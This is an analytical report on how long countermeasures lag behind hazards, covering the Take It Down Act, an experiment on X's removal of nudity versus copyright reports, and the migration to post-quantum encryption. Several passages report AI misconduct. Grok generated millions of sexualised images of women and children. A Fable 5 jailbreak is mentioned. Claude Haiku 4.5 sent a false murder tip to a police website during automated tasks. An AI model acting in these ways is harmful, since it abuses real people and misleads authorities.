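American lawmakers first targeted the people who share intimate images without consent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, counted 48 states with laws against it. These laws mostly punish the perpetrator, if the police can identify one, and give the victim little help in getting the image removed. Federal law also shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post.

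President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also gave platforms a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. Since that year ended, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies, as WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) explains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

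Judging by Reddit's ban, detection therefore took a few months at most. Congress took about seven more years to pass a federal law, which gave platforms one year to prepare.

### One kind of image, two reporting forms

In 2024, before the Act, Li and colleagues tested how much a legal duty changes a platform's behaviour. They used AI to make nude pictures of five fictional women, and used face-recognition software and image searches to check that the pictures resembled no real person. They posted each picture ten times on X (formerly Twitter) from new accounts.

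The researchers reported half of the 50 posts as non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules forbid. They reported the other half as copyright infringement. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a federal law, requires platforms to act promptly on such complaints.

| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
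| Average time from report to removal | 20.3 hours | No removals |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

X removed the copyright cases within about a day, so it had the staff and software to act that quickly. The most likely reason for the difference is that X could lose money by ignoring a copyright complaint but faced no federal penalty for ignoring a nudity report. "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies," Li told Hindi (2026) of the University of Michigan in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*.

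The test was small, and some of the difference could come from the extra detail in the copyright complaints. These have to include a name, an address and a legal statement, and X asked for more information when the researchers tried a shorter version. X also removed all the copies of one picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions. Even with five decisions on each side, a complete split between the two kinds of report would arise by chance only about once in 126 tries.

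The posts had been online for at least ten days when the researchers reported them, and X had removed none of them on its own. In a preliminary test, reporting one copy of a picture did not get another copy removed, even when the same account had posted both, so a victim would have had to find and report every copy.

Copyright law is a poor substitute for a privacy law, as the same research group argues in *A Law of One's Own* (2024). Whoever takes a photograph normally owns the copyright, so a woman can file a copyright complaint over a selfie but usually not over a picture taken by a former partner. X also passes the complaint, including the victim's name and address, to the person who posted the image.

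### Eleven days of Grok

Seven months after Trump signed the Act, and almost five months before its removal duty began, X began producing the images as well as spreading them. On 29 December 2025, it started letting users alter real photographs by sending a short request to Grok, a chatbot built into X. Elon Musk owns both X and xAI, the company that makes Grok. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and the results appeared publicly on X.

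The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 Grok images, and classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised. Grok had made about 4.6 million images in the period studied, so CCDH estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts this to 190 a minute for 11 days.

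With a sample this large, sampling error could change the total by only about 30,000 either way, far less than a different definition of "sexualised" could. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) gives a conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women, at least 41 percent of what Grok posted in nine days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent of more than 20,000 images. Some of these pictures harmed nobody, such as one of Musk in a bikini, which he reposted, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

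CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children. That estimate implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

No daily counts are public, so estimating the share of images made before each response requires an assumption about how they were spread over the 11 days. The simplest is an equal number each day. But the Times counted 4.4 million Grok images of all kinds in nine days, compared with CCDH's 4.6 million in 11. If the Times' nine days were the last nine of the 11, Grok made only about 200,000 images in the first two. The last column of the table uses this slower start and assumes that the sexualised share stayed the same.

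| Date | What happened | Sexualised images already made, if spread evenly | With a slow start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December | X opens image editing to users | 0% | 0% |
| 3 January | News reports quote a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards" | 45% | 36% |
| 5 January | The UK regulator Ofcom writes to X | 64% | 57% |
| 9 January | X limits the feature to paying users | 100% | 100% |
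| 10–11 January | Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily block Grok | 100% | 100% |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 100% | 100% |
| 14 January | X adds technical limits on undressing people | 100% | 100% |

The percentages refer only to CCDH's 3 million images, and its count ended as the first restriction began. The dates of X's restrictions come from The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. At the average rate before the first restriction, users would have made another 1.4 million images between 9 and 14 January, but the real number was probably much lower because only paying users could still use the feature on X.

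An early estimate also suggests a slow start. The AI-detection company Copyleaks identified about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Copyleaks called its figure conservative and counted only the images it could observe, so the different methods probably explain much of the rise to CCDH's average of 190 a minute.

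Slow detection can't explain the delay, because the images were appearing on X's own site and *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the complaints within five days of the launch. The time needed to develop better limits can't explain much of it either, because xAI runs Grok on its own computers and could have switched the editing feature off for everyone while it worked on them. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 once the US government intervened. A chatbot wrote the post about "lapses in safeguards", so its claim that a repair was urgently under way is weak evidence of what the company was doing.

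X introduced its first restriction on the day of Ofcom's deadline for a response, and added technical limits two days after the formal investigation opened. This timing suggests that regulators hurried the company. But National Technology News' *UK watchdog investigates X over Grok sexualised image abuse* reports that X was also facing public anger and blocks in two countries, so the effects of these pressures are hard to separate.

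A formal ruling takes much longer than a letter because Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let X respond before it can find that X broke the law. Ofcom had not reached a final decision as of its latest published update, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. The European Commission is also investigating X under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* compares the two investigations.

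Restricting the feature also did not remove the images already online. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. If the sample is representative, between 6,000 and 7,000 such images were still accessible across the platform. According to Engadget, the separate Grok app could reportedly still undress people in photographs after X's restrictions of 14 January.

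The Take It Down Act's removal duty would have helped only a little if it had already applied, because it works one request at a time and gives platforms 48 hours to remove each image. At 190 a minute, Grok would have made about 546,000 more sexualised images in that time, so only a limit on the tool itself could have kept up with the volume.

Some governments have since moved to ban the tools themselves. Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns Grok's behaviour but argues that the law is probably unconstitutional because it is too broad. If the court agrees, lawmakers will have to replace a law they wrote too hastily. The EU agreed in May 2026 to prohibit nudification apps from 2 December, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance consultancy.

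### The Act's first months

On 11 May 2026, before the deadline, the FTC wrote to at least 15 large technology companies to remind them of their duties, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). On 19 May it opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one. The next day it sent warning letters to 12 companies whose tools undress people in photographs, because the companies appeared to have no removal process.

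These steps were quick, but the agency does not seem to have sued any platform under the Act yet. In late September it was still asking victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

Prosecutors have done more against people and websites that publish the images. Federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests in May. The government also seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, two websites that distributed AI-made sexual images, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* by NCOSE, an advocacy group that supports the law.

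Most large platforms had a reporting form ready in time. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 of them three times in the week before the deadline and found a way to report sexual deepfakes on all except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find. Bluesky's was under "Adult content", and it also required an account, which a victim may not have.

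X now has a specific option for reporting content under the Act, as The Dallas Express' *Take It Down Act Enforced* describes. X can therefore face a federal penalty over nudity reports, which it could not in 2024. It is unclear how quickly X acts on these reports, because nobody appears to have published a new test and the platforms have released no removal times. X also had a reporting form in 2024, but all 25 of the researchers' nudity reports went unanswered.

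The duty to find copies may matter as much as the deadline. Platforms can compute a digital fingerprint of a reported image and block new uploads that match it. Meta says it already does this for known intimate images. But people can often defeat the matching by editing the picture, and the Act covers only identical copies. Orrick notes that it is unclear what counts as "reasonable efforts" to find them.

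Victims still do most of the detection. Li told Hindi that victims have to search for deepfakes of themselves, document them, report them, and start again when the deepfakes reappear on another site. Many deepfakes also circulate in private groups that victims cannot see.

### How much a deadline can prevent

Posts usually get most of their views soon after they appear. A simple model gives each post a half-life, the time it takes to receive half of its remaining views. If the half-life is h hours, removing the post t hours after it appears prevents 2^(−t/h) of the views it would otherwise have received.

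Suppose an image would eventually get 10,000 views, and every 12 hours it gets half of its remaining views. Removing it after 24 hours prevents 2,500 views, and removing it after 48 hours prevents 625. But the Act's 48 hours start when the platform receives a valid request. If the victim finds and reports the image after two days and the platform takes the full 48 hours, the image stays up for 96 hours, and removing it prevents only 39 views.

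The 12-hour half-life is an assumption, though a reasonable one for a busy platform. Li and colleagues cite research in which popular hashtags lost attention after 17 hours. On a site where people find old material by searching, the half-life could be months, and late removal would prevent much more.

Views are also an imperfect measure of this harm. One view by an employer or a classmate can do more damage than thousands by strangers, and an image that appears in searches for the victim's name can hurt her years later. Anyone who saves a copy can also repost it, and the wait for removal then starts again. Removal after four days therefore helps a victim more than the 39 views suggest, but still much less than removal on the first day.

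Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, studied how removal delays affect exposure to illegal content in general. They simulated a network of about 10,000 users, based on Twitter data, who post messages and reshare what they see. Each illegal post has the same chance of removal at every step, and a removed post disappears from everyone's feed. The researchers compared different average delays with no removal at all.

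When the average delay was below nine hours, removal prevented about 95 to 100 percent of the exposure. At one day it prevented about 60 percent, and beyond 46 days it had almost no effect on the amount of illegal content in circulation. Early removal is so effective in this model partly because it also stops people from resharing the post.

Truong and colleagues also estimated real delays from removals that five platforms reported to an EU database in 2024.

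| Platform | Estimated average time from posting to removal |
|---|---|
| TikTok | 6 days |
| Facebook | 31 days |
| Instagram | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 136 days |
| YouTube | 286 days |

These averages mix very different material. More than 90 percent of YouTube's cases were copyright violations, so its 286-day average is a poor measure of how quickly it removes intimate images. TikTok, the only platform with separate figures for intimate images, removed about 12,000 of them after an average of 6 days. That is six times the delay at which the simulation prevented 60 percent of exposure. The researchers left X out because its data looked unreliable. The database also omits the worst cases, which are posts that platforms never removed.

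Most of the delay seems to come before anyone notifies the platform. Truong and colleagues note that most platforms report a median response time of under 24 hours after a notice. A 48-hour deadline therefore changes little at a platform that already answers reports within a day, though it could change a great deal at one that ignores them, as X did in Li's test. Shortening the delay before a notice requires earlier detection, such as by matching uploads against known images before anyone sees them.

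### Wrongful removals

Critics of the Act worry that its short deadline leads platforms to delete images before checking them, or without checking them at all. A platform that wrongly keeps an image online risks a fine, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that these incentives push companies to "just remove it".

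Failing to remove an illegal post can cost a platform far more than deleting a lawful one. Suppose that deleting a lawful post costs $10 in lost business, while failing to remove an illegal one always leads to the maximum fine of $53,088. The platform would save money by deleting any post with more than about a 1 in 5,300 chance of being illegal. In practice the FTC will penalise few of these failures, if any, which weakens the incentive to delete. But even if only one failure in 100 led to the fine, the threshold would be about 1 in 53.

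People can also abuse the system by reporting lawful images they dislike. Pfefferkorn fears that false reports will target transgender people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech. Trump told Congress in 2025 that he planned to use the law for himself, claiming that nobody was treated worse online.

Li's test provides some accidental evidence of this danger. The researchers filed the 25 copyright complaints in the names of people who did not exist, with randomly generated addresses. X accepted every complaint and suspended all five accounts. The legal pressure that made removal fast therefore also made the process easy to fool. A malicious person could have used false details to remove somebody else's lawful pictures.

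Evidence on deadlines themselves is harder to interpret. Truong and colleagues use data from the think tank The Future of Free Speech, which tracked comments on Facebook and YouTube in three countries for two weeks in summer 2023. At the time, German law required large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours. France had passed a similar law, but its Constitutional Council struck it down because platforms would have had to judge what was illegal before a court could rule.

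| | Comments that disappeared | Share of those that were legal |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| France, Facebook | 1.2% | 92.1% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.5% | 94.6% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.5% | 98.9% |
| France, YouTube | 7.2% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.1% | 94.6% |

Almost all the comments that disappeared were legal, and the share was highest in Germany, as the critics would expect. But many of them broke the platforms' own rules or may have been deleted by their authors, so a legal comment that disappeared was not necessarily removed wrongly. Germany, which had the deadline, also did not consistently lose the most comments. It lost the most on YouTube, but on Facebook it lost half as many as France, which had no such deadline.

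Intimate images should also be easier to judge than political comments, because the removal request comes from the person shown or someone acting for them, and the platform doesn't have to decide whether an argument amounts to hate speech. It still has to decide whether the person consented, which is often impossible to tell from the image alone. Mistakes in either direction do harm, but wrongly leaving an image up is harder to undo, because a platform can restore a lawful picture within days but can't make people forget what they have seen.

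Truong and colleagues recommend immediate removal only in obvious cases. In doubtful cases, a platform could limit the harm by showing the post to fewer people while it checks. The Take It Down Act sets the same 48-hour limit for both kinds of case, so a platform that needs longer to check an image has to remove it or risk a fine.

Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks companies to publish how many requests they receive under the Act and how often they later reverse a removal. Reversal counts would leave out removals that nobody appeals, but they would give the first direct evidence of how many lawful images platforms remove because of the deadline. Publishing removal times as well would show how much faster victims are getting help.

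## Replacing encryption before it can be broken

Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer would break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. No publicly known machine is large enough yet, and a replacement has been ready since 2024. Unlike most countermeasures in the earlier cases, this one was ready before the attack it is meant to stop, but the US government expects its agencies to need until 2035 to deploy it.

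Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key over a line anyone can tap. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, for example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly but cannot recover them from the product in any reasonable time. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and needs much shorter keys. Both systems also provide digital signatures, which let a browser or phone check that a website or software update is genuine.

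In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a method that would let a quantum computer solve both problems quickly. The amount of work grows so slowly with the length of the key that longer keys are not a practical defence. The alternative is post-quantum cryptography, which NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) describes as a family of algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. These algorithms run on ordinary phones and servers. (NSA is the US National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own.)

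In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, someone who can tap a line stores encrypted data now and reads it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Updating the encryption later can't protect data that has already been recorded. Woollacott (2026) reports in *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* that these attacks were a leading concern of security agencies by September 2026.

### Mosca's inequality

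The mathematician Michele Mosca gave a simple test for when to start replacing encryption. Some data will become readable too early if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to migrate > years until the attack

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and expects a quantum computer that can break its current encryption in 12 years. The first two periods add up to 18 years, six more than the 12 available. A record sent today is safe because its secrecy expires two years before the attack. A record sent in year 5 must stay secret until year 15, so an attacker can read it three years too early. A record sent in year 8, just before the migration ends, can be read six years too early.

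The damage grows faster than the overrun. If we count one unit of exposure for each year that one year's records stay readable too long, the hospital's six-year overrun produces 6 × 6 ÷ 2 = 18 units.

| Years until the attack | Earliest exposed records | Exposure if migration takes 8 years | Exposure if it takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Sent 2 years from now | 18 | 2 |
| 8 | Sent 2 years ago | 50 | 18 |
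| 4 | Sent 6 years ago | 90 | 50 |

In the lower two rows, some records are already exposed, and even an instant migration would not protect them. The table assumes that an attacker records everything and that the hospital switches all its systems on the last day. Replacing the encryption on the most sensitive records first would reduce exposure.

The number of years until the attack is the hardest to estimate, and it can fall without any new hardware. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2025 Gidney had reduced the estimate to under a million.

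Old signatures, unlike encrypted traffic, are safe until the attack works, because nobody can use a future computer to forge a software update today. After that, a device that accepts even one old key is open to forgery. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, points out that authentication is secure only when no vulnerable keys are left in the chain of trust. A partial upgrade of key exchanges still helps, since upgrading nine tenths of them protects roughly nine tenths of the traffic, but new signatures protect nobody until devices stop accepting the old ones.

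### Eight years for the standards, eleven for the migration

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Shor finds the quantum attack |
| 2016 | The US standards agency NIST asks cryptographers for replacements |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the first three standards |
| June 2026 | President Trump signs an order with migration deadlines |
| October 2026 | NIST publishes its final transition report |
| 2030 | US deadline for key exchange in the most important systems |
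| 2031 | US deadline for digital signatures in those systems |
| 2035 | US agencies must finish |

The most relevant of the three standards that NIST (2024) published are ML-KEM, which lets computers agree on keys, and ML-DSA, which provides signatures. The source for the US deadlines is *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), an article on the news site The Record. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants the country's highest-priority systems to migrate by the end of 2030.

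The period between Shor's discovery and the start of NIST's process was longer than either later stage, but there was little urgency then. Writing the standards took eight years, and the planned migration takes eleven.

Researchers spent much of those eight years trying to break the candidates. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017), a page the agency still updates, lists five conferences between 2018 and the publication of the standards. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke one candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. If NIST had standardised SIKE in 2018 to save time, its users would have had to migrate twice. More recently, an attack significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a later signature standard, according to *Summary of the HAWK attack*, which Claude wrote.

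Deployment has gone fastest where a few companies control the software. About 70 percent of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, now uses ML-KEM, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Browsers update themselves, and Cloudflare can change its own servers, so most website owners and visitors didn't have to do anything.

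That 70 percent covers only key exchange. Valsorda writes that ML-DSA is nowhere near as widely available. The figure also measures traffic, so it barely reflects bank terminals, factory controllers and other devices that send little data but may stay in service for decades. Their owners first have to find out which algorithms each device uses. NSA warns that some equipment bought without post-quantum protection will need costly replacement, because an update can't add that protection.

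### Factoring records in September

In late 2026, three developments made old or new encryption look weaker, and much of the public discussion mixed them up.

| | Factoring records | Lattice attack | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became public | September | 30 November | 2 December |
| Target | Short RSA keys | The mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Algorithms now in use, not named |
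| Needs a quantum computer | No | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Practical now | Yes, up to 896 bits | No | No "immediate and widespread threat", according to US officials |

From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes how two people then broke the record, 16 days apart. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's coding agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used idle machines.

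Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of these chips could now break 1024-bit keys. Most websites that use RSA have keys of at least 2048 bits, which are much harder to break. The standard estimate of the work needed to factor a number N by the best published method is about

e^(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit record, and a 2048-bit key about 35 billion times as much. Old devices with short keys are therefore at risk, but faster software alone is very unlikely to make breaking 2048-bit keys feasible.

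### Anthropic's lattice results

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are endlessly repeating grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds. Both standards use lattices with extra structure, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster but gives attackers a pattern to exploit.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found. Three support the security of lattice systems. The other describes a new quantum attack on structured lattices. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several cryptographers, whose verdict is CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). (CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new expert panel.)

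CIRG concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. Even against their weakest versions, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The best attacks already known need much less computation, and even those are far from feasible.

For a lattice whose components have size n, the attack takes roughly n^(c × log n) steps, where c is a constant if the number of components stays fixed. This eventually grows much more slowly than the exponential number of steps that cryptographers had expected. But in both standards n is 256, and at that size the attack still takes more than 256^125, or 2^1000, steps. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding more components while n stays at 256, so the slower growth doesn't directly apply to them.

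CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon and does not know whether the improvements will ever matter in practice. It also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. CIRG still advises organisations to continue migrating, because a quantum computer could break today's RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. NIST (2026) agreed on 3 December that its post-quantum standards remain secure and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition.

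*Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) recounts an earlier false alarm. In 2024 a researcher named Chen claimed a quantum attack on lattices, and reviewers quickly found a fatal mistake in its ninth step. The new attack will not be refuted that way, because a computer has checked every step of its proof. The standards are protected instead by the amount of computation the attack needs.

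### The weaknesses nobody has published

On 2 December, NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The same day, NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems, which hold classified and military information, to speed up their migration to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. These operators already faced a 1 January deadline under NSA rules, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

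These discoveries are separate from the lattice attack. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that they concern other algorithms and are "not in the same ballpark" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics while testing unreleased models, and said that these weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

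No official source has named the affected algorithms. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, thinks they are probably the 256-bit elliptic curves that protect much of the web. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to look for these curves but accepts larger curves and RSA as temporary substitutes. Valsorda also infers that the attack works on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method would pose little danger without better quantum machines, and the agencies reported no progress on those.

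The guidance is weaker evidence than it looks, because NSA's current rules for national security systems already excluded the smaller curves. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken. But *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other hints that some of them may be. Security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, one of these curves, was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks that are still impractical. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whose company received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too.

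Some organisations have brought their deadlines forward. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to migrate their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than before. Google and the browser maker Mozilla are also moving faster. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which NIST approved on 21 October, set out the agency's approach. Six weeks later, according to Soghoian, NIST announced that it would soon publish a more aggressive timetable for retiring old algorithms. The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline, but Whitehouse said it was not optional.

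Keeping the details secret gives defenders time, as an embargo on a software flaw does. But a vendor can often patch a program within days, while replacing encryption takes years. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at NSA's request. The same report cites estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If a foreign laboratory found the weaknesses that soon after the American companies did, even Anthropic and OpenAI would probably still be replacing their encryption.

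Secrecy also makes the migration harder to plan. A company that knew P-256 was the problem could replace it first, while one that has to guess may spend months on systems that were safe. Soghoian fears a hurried upgrade of the whole internet, without the years of planning and testing that programmers had before 2000 to repair software that stored years as two digits.

### What the early start bought

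The new standards were designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, but they may already be protecting people from a different kind of attack. Most connections that use ML-KEM combine it with an older algorithm, usually a 256-bit elliptic curve, so an eavesdropper has to break both. If Valsorda is right about the curves, ML-KEM still protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, and the rest may not be safe for long. If NIST had waited until a quantum computer looked imminent, there might have been no tested replacement to deploy faster.

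An early start also means choosing a replacement before anyone knows how well it will last. Hybrids reduce that risk because an attacker must break both the old algorithm and the new one. Suppose the old algorithm has a 10 percent chance of being broken while a message must stay secret, and the new one has a 5 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both being broken is 0.5 percent. But the same AI models can search for weaknesses in both, so the true figure may be higher. Once a large quantum computer exists, the old algorithm adds no protection, and the chance rises to 5 percent.

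Cryptographers disagree about whether to keep the older half of a hybrid. On *The cr.yp.to blog* in June 2026, Daniel Bernstein questioned the case for dropping a low-overhead protection already in wide use. NSA had long discouraged hybrids because they add complexity, but its December guidance allows them, a change Valsorda attributes to the rush. The unpublished discoveries show why one algorithm isn't enough, but if they concern the elliptic curves, the older half of most hybrids now offers less protection.

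CIRG therefore recommends combining algorithms with different mathematical foundations, and wants NIST to standardise more of them even if they are slower. In March 2025, NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM. HQC uses error-correcting codes instead of lattices.

If ML-KEM failed, organisations would have to migrate again, and the cost would depend on how they had built their systems. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises designing systems so that their owners can swap one algorithm for another. A browser maker that had done this could replace ML-KEM in a routine update, while a factory with the algorithm fixed in its hardware would have to buy new equipment.

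A fast swap would protect only new messages. Anyone who had recorded hybrid traffic since 2024 and later gained both a quantum computer and a working attack on ML-KEM could read all of it, including medical records and state secrets meant to stay private for decades.

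## What made the lags long or short

The lags in these cases ranged from days to decades. For the cPanel, WordPress and PaperCut flaws, the lag in the table is counted from the first known attack, because nobody knows when an attacker could first have used them.

| Case | Hazard usable | Detected | Countermeasure ready | Most of those exposed have it | Slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cPanel flaw | By 23 February 2026 | April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | No public count | Detection |
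| WordPress flaw | 17 July 2026 | By 15 July 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Probably by 22 July 2026 | Deployment |
| PaperCut flaws | 26 August 2026 | 27 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 | By 10 September 2026 | Deployment |
| Open-source flaws found by Anthropic | Up to 27 years earlier | 2026 | 12 percent of reported flaws by 2 November 2026 | Not yet | Detection, for the oldest flaws |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | 9 June 2026 | By 11 June 2026 | Shutdown on 12 June 2026, new filter by 1 July | 12 June 2026 | Development of the filter |
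| AI-redesigned toxins | Before October 2023 | October 2023 | By December 2024 | Unknown | Deployment |
| COVID-19 | Late 2019 | By 11 January 2020 | 2 December 2020 | 2021 in the UK, later or never in over 90 countries | Development in the UK, deployment in much of the world |
| Bundibugyo virus | 24 April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | No approved vaccine yet | Not yet | Development |
| Sexual deepfakes | Late 2017 | By February 2018 | US law signed in May 2025, removal duty from May 2026 | Unknown | Development of the law |
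| Quantum attack on encryption | Not yet, as far as the public knows | 1994 | August 2024 | 2035, the US government's target | Development |

Each of the three stages was the slowest in at least one case. The 30-year lag for encryption needs careful interpretation, because most of it passed before NIST asked for replacements. The table has the fewest firm dates for when most of those exposed had protection, although that date matters most to them.

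### Whether anyone was watching

Attackers were using the cPanel and PaperCut flaws before either vendor had a patch. They had about nine weeks with cPanel because operators had no reason to check their logs, but only about a day with PaperCut, where a security firm noticed the attacks.

AI developers can miss things in their own records too. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder while generating and performing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

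A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar describes a similar delay, in which the company missed an April 2026 security incident for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The timing suggests that the delay was due more to Anthropic having no reason to look than to a lack of data.

People who detect a hazard sometimes want to keep it secret. The US National Security Agency knew for years about the Windows flaw behind WannaCry, a 2017 attack that locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) recounts that the agency warned Microsoft only after outsiders had obtained its method for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft therefore learned of the flaw years after the agency did.

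Early detection doesn't guarantee a short lag. Reddit banned sexual deepfakes within months of their appearance, but federal law did not require their removal for more than eight years. Testing for a hazard also helps only if the test can detect it. Health workers in the DRC sent samples to a laboratory early in the Bundibugyo outbreak, but the standard Ebola test missed the virus.

### Whether one party can update everyone

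WordPress could send its patch directly to most affected sites. Five days after the patch, Сизов (2026) reported in *Хакери використовують помилки WordPress, ставлячи під загрозу мільйони вебсайтів* that Daniel Card, a security consultant, had examined about 3,500 WordPress sites and estimated that fewer than 15 percent were vulnerable. In Lohn and Jackson's model, where owners install patches in their own time, only about 3 percent of systems would have the patch after five days.

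The contrast is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Card's sample may not represent all sites, and some of the safe ones ran old versions that never contained the flaw. But the forced update clearly reached people who would not have installed it themselves. TIC's en la Web's *Wp2shell y la actualización forzada* (2026) reports that some of its writer's clients had switched off automatic updates and still woke up to find the new version installed.

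The same advantage let Anthropic switch off Fable 5 for everyone at once, and it helped browser makers and Cloudflare bring post-quantum encryption to most of Cloudflare's browser traffic. By contrast, PaperCut's customers mostly had to patch their own servers, and attackers broke into hundreds of them after the warning.

WannaCry shows how much damage can occur when millions of owners each have to install a patch themselves. Microsoft had released the patch two months before the attack, but the attack still caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone.

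The same problem can occur within one organisation. In March 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications. It patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application, because it relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed them roughly 11 weeks later.

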